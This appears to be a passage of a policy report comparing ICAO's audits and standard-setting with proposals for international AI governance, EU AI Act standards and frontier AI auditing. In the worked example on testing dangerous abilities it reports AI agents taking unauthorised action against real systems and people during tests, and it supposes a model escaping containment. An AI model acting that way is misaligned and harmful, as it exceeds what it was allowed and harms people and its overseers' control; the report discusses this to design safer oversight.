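Outsiders also need to know that the score on ICAO's website is the one the auditors gave. Bills (2025), in *Surfing ICAO's USOAP CMA online database*, found that this was not always clear. As a doctoral student comparing the methods of twelve national accident investigation authorities, he printed their scores from the website. When he looked again seven months later, several scores had changed a great deal, although the site gave the same date for the last audit.

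Bills eventually found problems with eight of the twelve countries' scores for accident investigation. These are some of the largest changes, with the year that ICAO gave for the last audit in brackets:

| State | September 2022 | July 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 72.7% (2008) | 6.9% (2008) | 68.6% (2008) |
| United Kingdom | 83.0% (2018) | 69.6% (2009) | 82.4% (2022) |
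| Sweden | 91.2% (2016) | 75.4% (2016) | 75.4% (2016) |
| Japan | 96.0% (2010) | 86.8% (2010) | 86.8% (2010) |

The date ICAO gave for Britain's last audit first moved back nine years and then forward to 2022, though ICAO's auditors did not examine accident investigation that year. ICAO was using one date for all eight audit areas, even if the latest audit covered only some of them. The world average for accident investigation also changed within minutes on one day in April 2023, rising from 53.4 to 54.0 and then to 54.6 per cent.

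Some of the changes may have been legitimate, since ICAO recalculates scores when it amends its questions. In November 2023 it told Bills that a revision of the checklist might have lowered the world average for accident investigation by 1.53 points. That could help explain moderate falls such as Japan's, but not a fall of 66 points followed by a recovery of 62. For the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, Bills learned that ICAO had changed, without announcing it, how it displayed the results of states with overseas territories. ICAO had told the Dutch that 6.9 per cent was correct, but later replaced it with 68.6 per cent. Two datasets that ICAO supplies to subscribers still had 6.94 and 72.73 per cent for the same Dutch audit.

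Bills sent ICAO a draft of his findings in November 2024 and had received no reply by June 2025. The full analysis, *Problematic international aviation safety data* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2025), appeared in *Transport Policy* that October. ICAO's audit newsletter of July 2026 discusses possible time limits on old results but does not mention the errors. Such limits would presumably remove a Dutch score from 2008 but would not prevent new errors.

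ICAO told the 2025 Assembly that 94 per cent of the states that gave feedback on its audit activities were satisfied. But those states can see their own results in ICAO's restricted system, so they are less likely to be misled by the public site. A researcher who uses a published score cannot easily notice a mistake, because the site does not keep earlier values. *ICAO USOAP CMA dataset issues 2022-2025* (Bills, 2025) makes its printouts public so that others can check them. Given the errors, anyone who studies the scores should keep a dated copy and check any sudden change. The errors do not discredit the whole database, because twelve countries are a small sample and accident investigation is only one area.

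Other countries' inspections and industry audits can reveal a mistaken or outdated score, but some governments want ICAO to rely on them less. South Africa's *Safety Data and Information from External Stakeholders in Support of USOAP CMA* (2025) asks ICAO to exclude outside results from its safety briefings on states and to judge a state's oversight only by ICAO's own audits. It argues that including the outside programmes could be unfair because they do not cover every country, and warns that their results might conflict with ICAO's for the same state. The concern about fairness is reasonable, but a disagreement between two audits is useful because it shows that at least one of them may be wrong or out of date.

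### Comparing public and confidential audits

ICAO's security audits, which began in 2002, offer a rough comparison with the public safety scores. They examine how well states protect aviation from attacks, for example by supervising the screening of passengers and cargo. ICAO does not publish individual states' results because a list of badly protected airports would help attackers. It posts serious unresolved faults, called significant security concerns, only on a secure portal.

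ICAO reported how many concerns each programme identified and resolved from 2022 to 2024. The number of concerns for each programme at the start of the period can be calculated from those figures.

| 2022–2024 | Safety concerns (public) | Security concerns (confidential) |
|---|---|---|
| Open at the start | 3 | 18 |
| Newly identified | 11 | 10 |
| Resolved | 5 | 4 |
| Open at the end | 9, in 6 states | 24, in 11 states |

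States resolved 5 of 14 public safety concerns (36 per cent), but only 4 of 28 confidential security concerns (14 per cent). This is consistent with publicity making governments act faster, but the numbers are small, and the two kinds of concern may differ in how hard they are to correct. A government can ground an airline that it certified badly, but it may need years to hire and train security inspectors. A lack of qualified inspectors with enough legal authority was a significant obstacle in 39 per cent of the states ICAO audited for security. Foreign governments may also react differently to the two kinds of concern.

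States averaged 72.01 per cent in the confidential security audits, about four points more than in the public safety audits. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of publishing scores, because the two programmes use different questions, and one set may be easier to satisfy.

The security audits show that a warning can work without publicity. States dealt with another 17 suspected security concerns before ICAO posted them even on the secure portal. Some governments may have wanted to keep the problem from other states, and others may have acted just because an auditor had pointed it out. Thailand also began its reforms after ICAO's confidential notice to other governments, months before the public red flag.

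Secrecy does not seem to make governments more willing to accept audits. States postponed 34 security activities in those three years, compared with ten safety activities, although the two programmes carried out similar numbers. If fear of bad publicity were the main reason for postponing, one would expect more postponements of safety activities, whose results are published.

A better test of publication would use the years after 2006, when states could publish either a full audit report or a one-page chart, and compare how quickly each group corrected the problems auditors found. Because states chose which to publish, researchers would have to allow for the possibility that governments already planning reforms were more willing to publish everything. ICAO has the audit records needed for this study. In 2026 it set up a study group to consider, among other things, how audit data can improve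 safety and how audits could focus more on outcomes. According to ICAO, the group is due to meet from September 2026 to May 2027.

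## Proposals for an AI body built on the ICAO model

No international organisation audits how well states supervise AI companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the main proposal for one, an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify the states that met them. States would restrict trade with any state without a certificate. The paper names ICAO as one of its models, although ICAO does not certify states.

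### How certification would work

*International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes "jurisdictional certification", so called because an international organisation would judge a state's system of regulation, not individual companies or models. The proposal covers only civilian AI and focuses on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which would have had to follow such rules.

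National regulators would do the daily work, as they do in aviation. The proposal outlines a law that each state might have to pass, with three kinds of licence. A company would need one licence to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power, and another for each model above a threshold, for example 10²⁴ calculations. A data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need a licence. Before a large training run, a company would tell its regulator which data and hardware it planned to use, and the company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. Data centres would have to turn away companies without a licence. The international organisation would check that each state had adopted the standards in law and could reliably enforce them.

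Certified states would refuse to import products that involved AI from uncertified states, and might also refuse to export advanced chips to them. The paper also suggests making these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments are often slow to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because each would prefer others to bear the burden. The restrictions would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to change its own law and risk losing its own certification. The paper acknowledges that this could backfire, because if one large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

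They also think the restrictions would be legal. World trade agreements let governments restrict trade for safety or essential security if the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily. However, lawyers can dispute whether those agreements cover AI.

A small state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf but keep the legal power to punish them. West African aviation authorities share inspectors in a similar way. With AI, as in aviation, a national official would have to act on what the outside inspectors found.

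### What the plan takes from aviation, shipping and finance

| Organisation | What it does | What the AI body would borrow |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Audits states' oversight of aviation and publishes scores | Audits of states, standards that draw on industry expertise, help for weak regulators |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Audits states' compliance with shipping rules, which other states can enforce by detaining ships or refusing them entry to port | Penalties that states impose themselves, under their own laws |
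| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Assesses states' measures against money laundering and puts weak performers on a "grey" or "black" list | Tests of whether laws achieve results, and a public verdict on each state |

The certificate draws more on the FATF than on ICAO. ICAO publishes a percentage, sets no pass mark and leaves other governments to decide how to respond to a low score. Trager and colleagues also make aviation sound stricter than it usually is. They write that the FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short of ICAO's standards, but airlines from a country in Category 2 can normally keep their existing flights. A ban on all AI products from an uncertified state would be much harsher than anything Thailand faced.

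A customs law requires a pass-or-fail judgment, so somebody would have to set the pass mark. In aviation each government sets its own, so China and Japan treated Thai airlines differently on the same evidence. A single certificate would remove that inconsistency, but it would expose the organisation to intense pressure whenever the United States or China was close to failing. It would also give no recognition to a state that had improved a great deal but still fell short.

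Trager and colleagues cite the fall in civil aviation accidents, from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, as evidence that such arrangements work, since passenger numbers rose several thousandfold over the same period. Like ICAO's own chart of accidents avoided, this comparison does not separate the effect of the arrangements from that of enormous improvements in aircraft and navigation. Their figures for the FATF are more relevant, showing that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But they acknowledge that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering has declined.

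### Setting standards without checking compliance

An AI organisation could adopt only some of ICAO's functions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that international bodies might do for AI, from safety research to controlling the supply of chips. Three of its authors, including Ho and Trager, also worked on the certification plan, so the two papers are not independent. Other authors worked for Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

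The institution in the paper that most resembles ICAO is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which could have two objectives. One is to harmonise national rules, which requires common standards and help for states in applying them, but no inspections. The other is to monitor compliance, which becomes necessary when states have a reason to undercut one another, for example by attracting AI companies with lax rules. The paper describes several degrees of monitoring. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. ICAO, the IMO and the FATF go further and examine how states regulate. Inspections of large data centres, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at nuclear sites, would go further still. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it would be for governments to agree on it.

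ICAO's history supports starting with standards, since governments accepted audits only decades later. But an AI organisation that postponed monitoring might know as little about its members' practices as ICAO did before its first checks, and AI changes much faster than aviation.

Ho and colleagues also raise a problem of scope that aviation hardly has. Billions of people already use AI, so the organisation would have to decide which systems were dangerous enough to regulate. A model at the frontier one year may be outdated and widely available the next.

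### Later proposals

Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would start work on the new organisation and that governments would agree on its structure within six months. Governments met in Britain in late 2023, but 28 countries and the EU signed only a declaration there. Some later writers have proposed a treaty instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for instance, recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, whereas the certification plan was designed to work without one, through national trade laws.

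The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also draws on aviation but differs from the 2023 certification plan on trade. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads its AI safety programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, one of the 2023 plan's twelve authors. Chinese research institutes and the conference's staff wrote the paper.

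They credit ICAO and the IMO with making international transport safer through common standards, accident investigation and audits. But they warn that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models", because AI acts autonomously, keeps changing and spreads into every sector. Their own proposals still have much in common with ICAO's methods. They want regular public assessments of whether states keep their commitments, with consequences for a state's reputation, and they want major economies to recognise one another's test results for high-risk uses. They would centre all of this on the United Nations, whereas Trager and colleagues were unsure whether the organisation they proposed should belong to the UN.

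The writers blame export controls and "small cliques" of countries with their own access rules for fragmenting international cooperation. Trager and colleagues had proposed export controls as an incentive and a small founding group as a possible way to begin. Chinese institutes have an obvious interest in opposing export controls, since the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But the 2023 plan does have a weakness here, because Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, as governments also restrict exports for other reasons. China could therefore meet every standard and still not get the chips, which would leave it with much less reason to take part.

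### Grading countries' AI rules

In November 2026 the same programme published an early set of country grades similar to ICAO's audit scores. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) grades 24 countries, from the United States and China to Ethiopia, on 22 indicators. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to place it in one of five tiers for each indicator, from S at the top to D at the bottom. Tiers S and A mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

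| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | about two-thirds |
| Coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators | more than half |
| Independent verification and compliance reviews | more than 40% |
| Response to incidents and later improvement | around 40% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | around a quarter |
| Limits on how companies deploy AI | about a fifth |

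ICAO has found the same pattern in aviation, where states do better at writing rules than at acting on problems.

The method has some of the strengths of an ICAO audit. The researchers required evidence for each answer and did not treat the adoption of a rule as proof that anyone applied it. They published their questions and criteria, so others can repeat the work. But they relied on public documents, while ICAO's auditors can interview officials and read internal files, so a government that publishes little may get a lower grade than it deserves. The researchers also worked mostly at institutions in China, one of the countries they graded. ICAO's mixed audit teams reduce this kind of conflict of interest.

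Some of the criteria are easy to meet. A country can reach tier A on laws and policies if its government has submitted an AI bill to the legislature and one of its regulators has opened an investigation into an AI product. A country with no AI law in force could therefore count as having stable arrangements. An ICAO auditor would probably not accept a bill as evidence of a country's aviation law.

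The researchers did not combine the grades into overall scores, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking. This avoids the distortions of ICAO's equally weighted score. It probably also made the comparison easier to publish and easier for a government with poor grades to ignore.

### How AI differs from aviation

An inspector can check an airline's records to see whether its aircraft reported their positions every fifteen minutes, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether an AI model is safe. The World Internet Conference researchers point out that the same model can get different results depending on how evaluators classify risks and which tests they use. Supporters of certification can reply that the organisation would judge regulators, not models, and could already check whether a regulator has legal powers, qualified staff and the ability to stop a dangerous release.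 Some useful tests of models are also fairly simple, such as whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack. This reply is good for laws and staffing but weaker for inspections, because an auditor could confirm that officials had examined a model but not that they had looked for the right dangers.

Aviation authorities also learn from accidents, but AI has no comparable record. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference. But the monitor collects media reports and sorts them automatically, so the increase partly reflects how much journalists write about AI. Governments can improve the record, for example by adopting the common format for reporting incidents that the OECD proposed in 2025. Better reporting would help most with frequent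 harms such as fraud. For catastrophic risks, the evidence comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement, and waiting for an accident to provide more is unacceptable. Unlike crash investigators, evaluators can run the same model through thousands of trials before its release, though it is less certain how far its behaviour in trials predicts its behaviour in use.

Rivalry between the leading states is probably the hardest obstacle. In 2022 private investment in AI was about $47 billion in the United States and $13 billion in China, and no other country reached $5 billion. Trager and colleagues concede that the leading states have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power, and that each might use an international inspector to learn a rival's secrets. Under their plan, only national regulators would inspect companies, and the international organisation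 would examine the regulators.

This protects many secrets but not all. Suppose the organisation requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and an American company then finds a method that needs only a tenth as many. A model trained just below the limit could now be as capable as one that used to need almost 10²⁵ calculations. The organisation should lower the limit, but the US government would not want to explain why. The paper suggests that the organisation could consider a state's recommendation without the technical reasons, as the IAEA sometimes uses intelligence without knowing its source, but acknowledges that a rival would find such a recommendation less convincing.

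The threat of exclusion would also be weakest against the states that matter most. Japan could easily do without new Thai flights, but few countries would give up both American and Chinese AI. But an organisation that only had to watch the home states of a few leading developers could audit them far more often than ICAO audits its members. Frequent audits would be useful to other governments even if nobody punished a bad result.

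Military AI would be outside the organisation's remit, as military aircraft are outside the Chicago Convention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports repeated exemptions for defence and national security in existing national AI rules, and notes that governments often do not publish the rules that apply instead. Trager and colleagues would start with civilian AI because private companies lead its development and arms control is slow. They also expect civilian standards to influence military ones. But the line between civilian and military is harder to draw than in aviation, because a bank and an army can use the same AI model, whereas an airliner is poorly suited to combat. The plan exempts only AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, so a commercial model would presumably stay covered even if an army bought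 it, but a government could escape the rules by taking over the project.

Finally, governments need one another's cooperation less in AI than in aviation, because a company can offer a model abroad without the permission an airline needs. Trager and colleagues reply that companies would still prefer one set of rules to many, and that those under strict rules at home would push for equally strict rules abroad. American industry apparently supported the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, partly for this reason.

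The import ban would still be difficult to enforce. The plan would require any AI used in developing a product to come from a certified state. If a carmaker's engineers wrote brake software with the help of a model from an uncertified state, a customs officer could not tell by looking at the car. Export restrictions on chips are more practical, because chips are physical goods and few countries make the advanced ones.

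### What governments are planning

Several international bodies for AI now exist or are being set up, but none combines standards and audits as ICAO does. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held their first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva the same month. Both are meant to build agreement about risks and policies. ICAO's members could largely skip that step because they already shared the goal of preventing aircraft crashes.

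Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Its purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI. It could eventually help states with weak regulators, as ICAO does, but the World Internet Conference report describing its founding does not mention any power to audit members.

Government testing institutes from several countries have tested AI systems together through an international network, and in February 2026 they published points of agreement on automated testing. This resembles the preparatory work of ICAO's panels, but the network has no equivalent of ICAO's Council to turn the results into standards.

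Britain wants a broader political agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

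Two of these subjects correspond to things ICAO does. Disclosure of incidents could give AI something like aviation's accident reports, if governments agreed on what companies must report and who would investigate. Independent checks could develop into audits, but it is not yet clear whether they would apply to companies, governments or both. ICAO audits governments, so only checks on governments would resemble its audits. The announced subjects do not include published scores, help for weak regulators or trade restrictions. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which any serious agreement would need, but most of ICAO's 193 members do not belong to it.

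*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. ICAO's audits, by contrast, start with national law, so an AI audit on the same model would have little to examine in a country without an AI law.

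## How AI standards are made today, and what ICAO's methods would change

AI already has international technical standards, but national standards bodies, many of them private, approve them without a vote by governments. They work through two main committees: ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which works worldwide, and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European committee missed its deadlines, and in July 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act.

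### SC 42 and the worldwide standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created SC 42 as a joint committee in 2017. According to ISO, the American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat, and Wael Diab is chair until the end of 2027. The committee's programme includes basic AI concepts, data, trustworthiness and applications, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

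Each country has one member on SC 42, its national standards body. Participating members vote, while observer members only follow the work. The American member is a private non-profit organisation, so the US government does not control the American vote. Another 29 organisations have liaison status, which gives them access to documents but no vote. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and EUROCAE, the aviation standards body. SC 42 therefore hears from a wider range of interests than ICAO's Commission, whose observers all come from aviation.

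A new ISO standard starts with a proposal, and enough members must offer experts before work begins. The experts write a draft in a working group, and the committee comments on it until members broadly agree. National bodies then have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If it still needs technical changes, a final vote follows. ISO allows most projects between eighteen months and three years, about as long as ICAO takes for a simple subject.

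ISO's members must review each standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ICAO's usual procedure has no such step after a standard starts to apply. But five years is a long time in AI. ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's best-known standard, appeared in December 2023, so its first review need not happen until 2028.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company must have an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It can hire a certification firm to confirm that it does all this. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on what a model can do, so a well-organised company could hold a certificate and still release a dangerous model. The standard is closer to ICAO's Annex on safety management than to an airworthiness standard.

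### JTC 21 and the delay to the AI Act

The AI Act puts heavy duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The law sets the objectives and leaves technical details to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements that the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance another way.

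CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records what happened to the deadlines. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the dates for the first finished standard.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
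| May 2023 | The European Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After CEN and CENELEC miss that deadline, a new request gives them until August 2025, which they also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a faster procedure, with a target of late 2026 |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU adopts the postponement |
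| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 begins to give companies the presumption of compliance |

The first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act took 41 months from the first request, and in October the rest were still in development. Drafting was the main problem, as it is at ICAO. In 2024 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that experts had often struggled to agree on which new standards the Act required and what each should cover.

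CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the response, in which a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would comment on the drafts before a public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and address any comments in the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

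The small drafting group was sensible because it dealt with the stage that caused the delay. Skipping the vote is harder to defend, because it saves at most a few months and could leave a fault pointed out during the enquiry in the published standard until the next edition. At ICAO, by contrast, the Commission stopped a procedure for lost radio contact in 2025 because the right specialists had not checked it. EN 18286 did go through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

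EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a provider organises and documents its work, under Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says that "This standard changes everything", because companies still need standards on risk management, cybersecurity and the records a system keeps of its own operation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed parts of the Act. It moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old dates. Its preamble lists late standards and guidance as reasons for the delay, but also governments' slowness in setting up national authorities, so better standards work alone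 would not have kept the original timetable.

ICAO made a similar mistake with drones when its Council set a date for one package of rules before the related packages were ready. The EU set its date even earlier, in a law it passed before any of the standards existed. The European Commission first proposed that the postponed rules start after it had confirmed that standards or other help were available, and no later than the present dates. The final law has fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but could again prove too early.

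### ICAO and the AI bodies compared

| | ICAO | SC 42 | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | Panels of specialists from states and industry | Experts from national standards bodies | Experts from national standards bodies, at the European Commission's request |
| Who decides whether a draft is mature? | The Commission | The committee itself | The committee itself, with advice from European Commission officials |
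| Who votes? | The Council; a majority of states can then block the result | National standards bodies | National standards bodies, unless they skip the formal vote |
| Is the text free? | ICAO sells the Annexes, but national laws that apply them are public | Usually not | Usually not |
| Must anyone declare a departure? | Yes, every state that departs from a standard | No | No, but a company loses the presumption of compliance |
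| What happens after an incident? | Investigators can send recommendations to ICAO, and the Council can act urgently | A member can propose a revision before the five-year review | A member can propose a revision; governments can also object to the standard |

The most important difference is that neither AI committee has a separate group of experts between the people who draft and the people who vote. JTC 21 comes closest. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow the committee's work without a vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts at once. The Commission also reviews each finished standard before citing it. When it relied more on outside consultants, serious faults were often found only at this final review.

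But these officials mainly check whether a standard fits the law. The European Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the law's requirements and the correct procedure was followed. ICAO's commissioners can question the technical content, and in 2025 they rewrote much of a proposal on air traffic flow.

After an incident, any EU government or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard that the European Commission has already cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. This safeguard can remove a faulty standard's legal effect, but JTC 21 would still have to write a better one. SC 42 has no regular supply of incident reports like the accident findings that national investigators send to ICAO.

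Outsiders have trouble following the European work. JTC 21's drafts are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Companies can see them by joining a national committee. In *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, offers members "privileged access" to the work of both JTC 21 and SC 42.

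Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The group had asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the experts involved, but the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them. In a decision of 25 November 2026, recorded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open. ICAO, by contrast, publishes the names of its commissioners and who nominated them.

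AI standards have no real counterpart to ICAO's system of differences. A national standards body can vote for ISO/IEC 42001 while its government requires nothing similar, and the government has no differences to declare because the standard does not bind it. Declaring differences would make sense for AI only if governments first agreed to put common standards into their own laws.

### A worked example: testing for dangerous abilities

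Neither the AI Act's standards programme nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides a common test of whether a powerful model is too dangerous to release. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It relies instead on a code of practice, which does not give companies the presumption of compliance. Suppose governments used ICAO's procedure to write a standard for such a test.

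The work would start with a job card describing the problem. Developers choose many of their own tests, so a regulator cannot easily compare two models. The tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

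A panel of specialists in biology, computer security and model testing would then write a draft. It might require developers to determine before release whether a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The tests would have to bring out the model's full abilities without exposing real people or systems to harm. This requirement might apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in a 2025 California law.

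This would be a performance-based standard, like fifteen-minute aircraft tracking. Compliance would be harder to check, though, because experts may disagree about what counts as substantial help with a weapon. The panel would therefore need a separate technical document with tests and pass marks, much as ICAO leaves the details of flight recorders to engineers.

The panel would also have to decide whether to publish the test questions. If it did, developers could train their models to do well on them, and some questions might help an attacker. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of AI companies, customers and regulators. Withholding test questions and their weighting brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests, but moved them further apart on a few. The simulation measured satisfaction, not danger, and the paper presents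 its results as hypotheses. The mixed results are still a reason to check whether a secret test works before putting it in a standard. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the duty and the criteria, and let only accredited testers see the questions.

A standing expert commission would help most at the preliminary review. It could ask three institutes to test the same model separately. If one found the model dangerous and the other two did not, the draft would not be ready, no matter how many governments supported it. The commission could also make sure computer security specialists had checked how the biologists proposed to contain their tests. SC 42 and JTC 21 have to rely on the drafters or on national bodies to notice such gaps.

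Governments would reply to the State letter mainly about what they could implement and when. A government with no staff to check developers' results, for example, would declare a difference, stating that developers in its territory test their own models and nobody repeats the tests. A hospital regulator abroad could read this and ask for an independent test before letting hospitals use one of those models. Many countries would probably file differences at first, which would be embarrassing but useful, since no list of these differences exists today.

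Staggered applicability dates would let the standard start where companies are ready. An invented timetable might look like this:

| Requirement | Time after adoption |
|---|---|
| Developers above the threshold test their models and report the results | 3 months |
| National regulators have qualified staff to check the reports | 12 months |
| Independent testers repeat the most important tests | A recommended practice at first; a standard after 24 months if there are enough testers |

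Leading developers already link release decisions to their own tests of dangerous abilities, so three months should be enough for them. Regulators would need longer to recruit. Making independent testing a recommended practice first would avoid repeating the problem with aircraft distress tracking, where the deadline came before the equipment was available. The risk is that developers would keep checking their own work for two years.

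The commission would also have to decide what to do about models already in use. The EU's new timetable exempts existing types of high-risk system until their design changes significantly, much as ICAO exempts older aircraft types from new airworthiness standards. An airliner's design may stay almost the same for decades, but developers keep modifying AI models. The standard should therefore require a new test for dangerous abilities after any change that could make a model more capable, even if its name stays the same.

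### Where two years is too long

ICAO's usual two-year review would be too slow for the tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best available. By that definition, a model at the frontier when the review begins will usually have fallen behind it before the review ends. Even the four months between the Council's vote and the date an amendment takes effect would be too long if a model had just escaped a test in a new way.

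Governments could keep the slow procedure for setting the duty to test and use a faster one for the test methods. A small technical group might update the test document every three months, and within days of a serious incident. If an AI agent escaped from a test computer, for example, the group could immediately require stronger isolation. National law would refer to the latest version of the document, so parliaments would not have to pass a new law for each update.

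The drawback is that governments would accept requirements they had not seen. Developers employ many of the people best qualified to write the tests, and these people might weaken a test that their employers' models failed. The standing commission could limit this risk by reviewing each update afterwards and reversing it if necessary. Small regulators could not keep up with frequent updates, but only countries that host large developers or testers would need to follow every version. ICAO has less freedom to work this way because every airline and national authority has to put its rules into practice.

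### Today's audits examine companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety claims and practices. Trager and Harack, who also worked on the plan to certify states, are among its many contributors. The auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

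The paper describes four levels of assurance:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; a starting point for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More confidential information and less reliance on the company's word; a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Greater confidence than level 2, but not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible |

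Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and they want new releases or serious incidents to trigger a fresh review. ICAO could learn from this, since its published scores can stay in place for more than a decade.

In the United States, six companies plan to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline comes from a voluntary accord with the US government on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews and standards for the controls will follow in January. The companies will therefore hire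 auditors before agreeing the standards for the controls. This may be a practical way to start quickly, but it gives them a chance to choose auditors who expect little of them.

States don't choose their ICAO auditors, but these companies will hire their own. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies.

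Private auditors may not be suitable for every job. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. In aircraft certification, public authorities help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, and that private firms audit management and security under public supervision. It estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. The study is better evidence of common practice than of effectiveness, because it did not measure which regimes prevented the most harm.

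### Five questions for an AI regulator

An ICAO-style audit would instead ask whether the national regulator could notice a mistake by a developer or its private auditor, and make the company correct it. These five questions adapt some of ICAO's critical elements:

| Protocol question | Critical element | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the regulator examine a model before release and stop the release if necessary? | Basic law | The law and any orders made under it |
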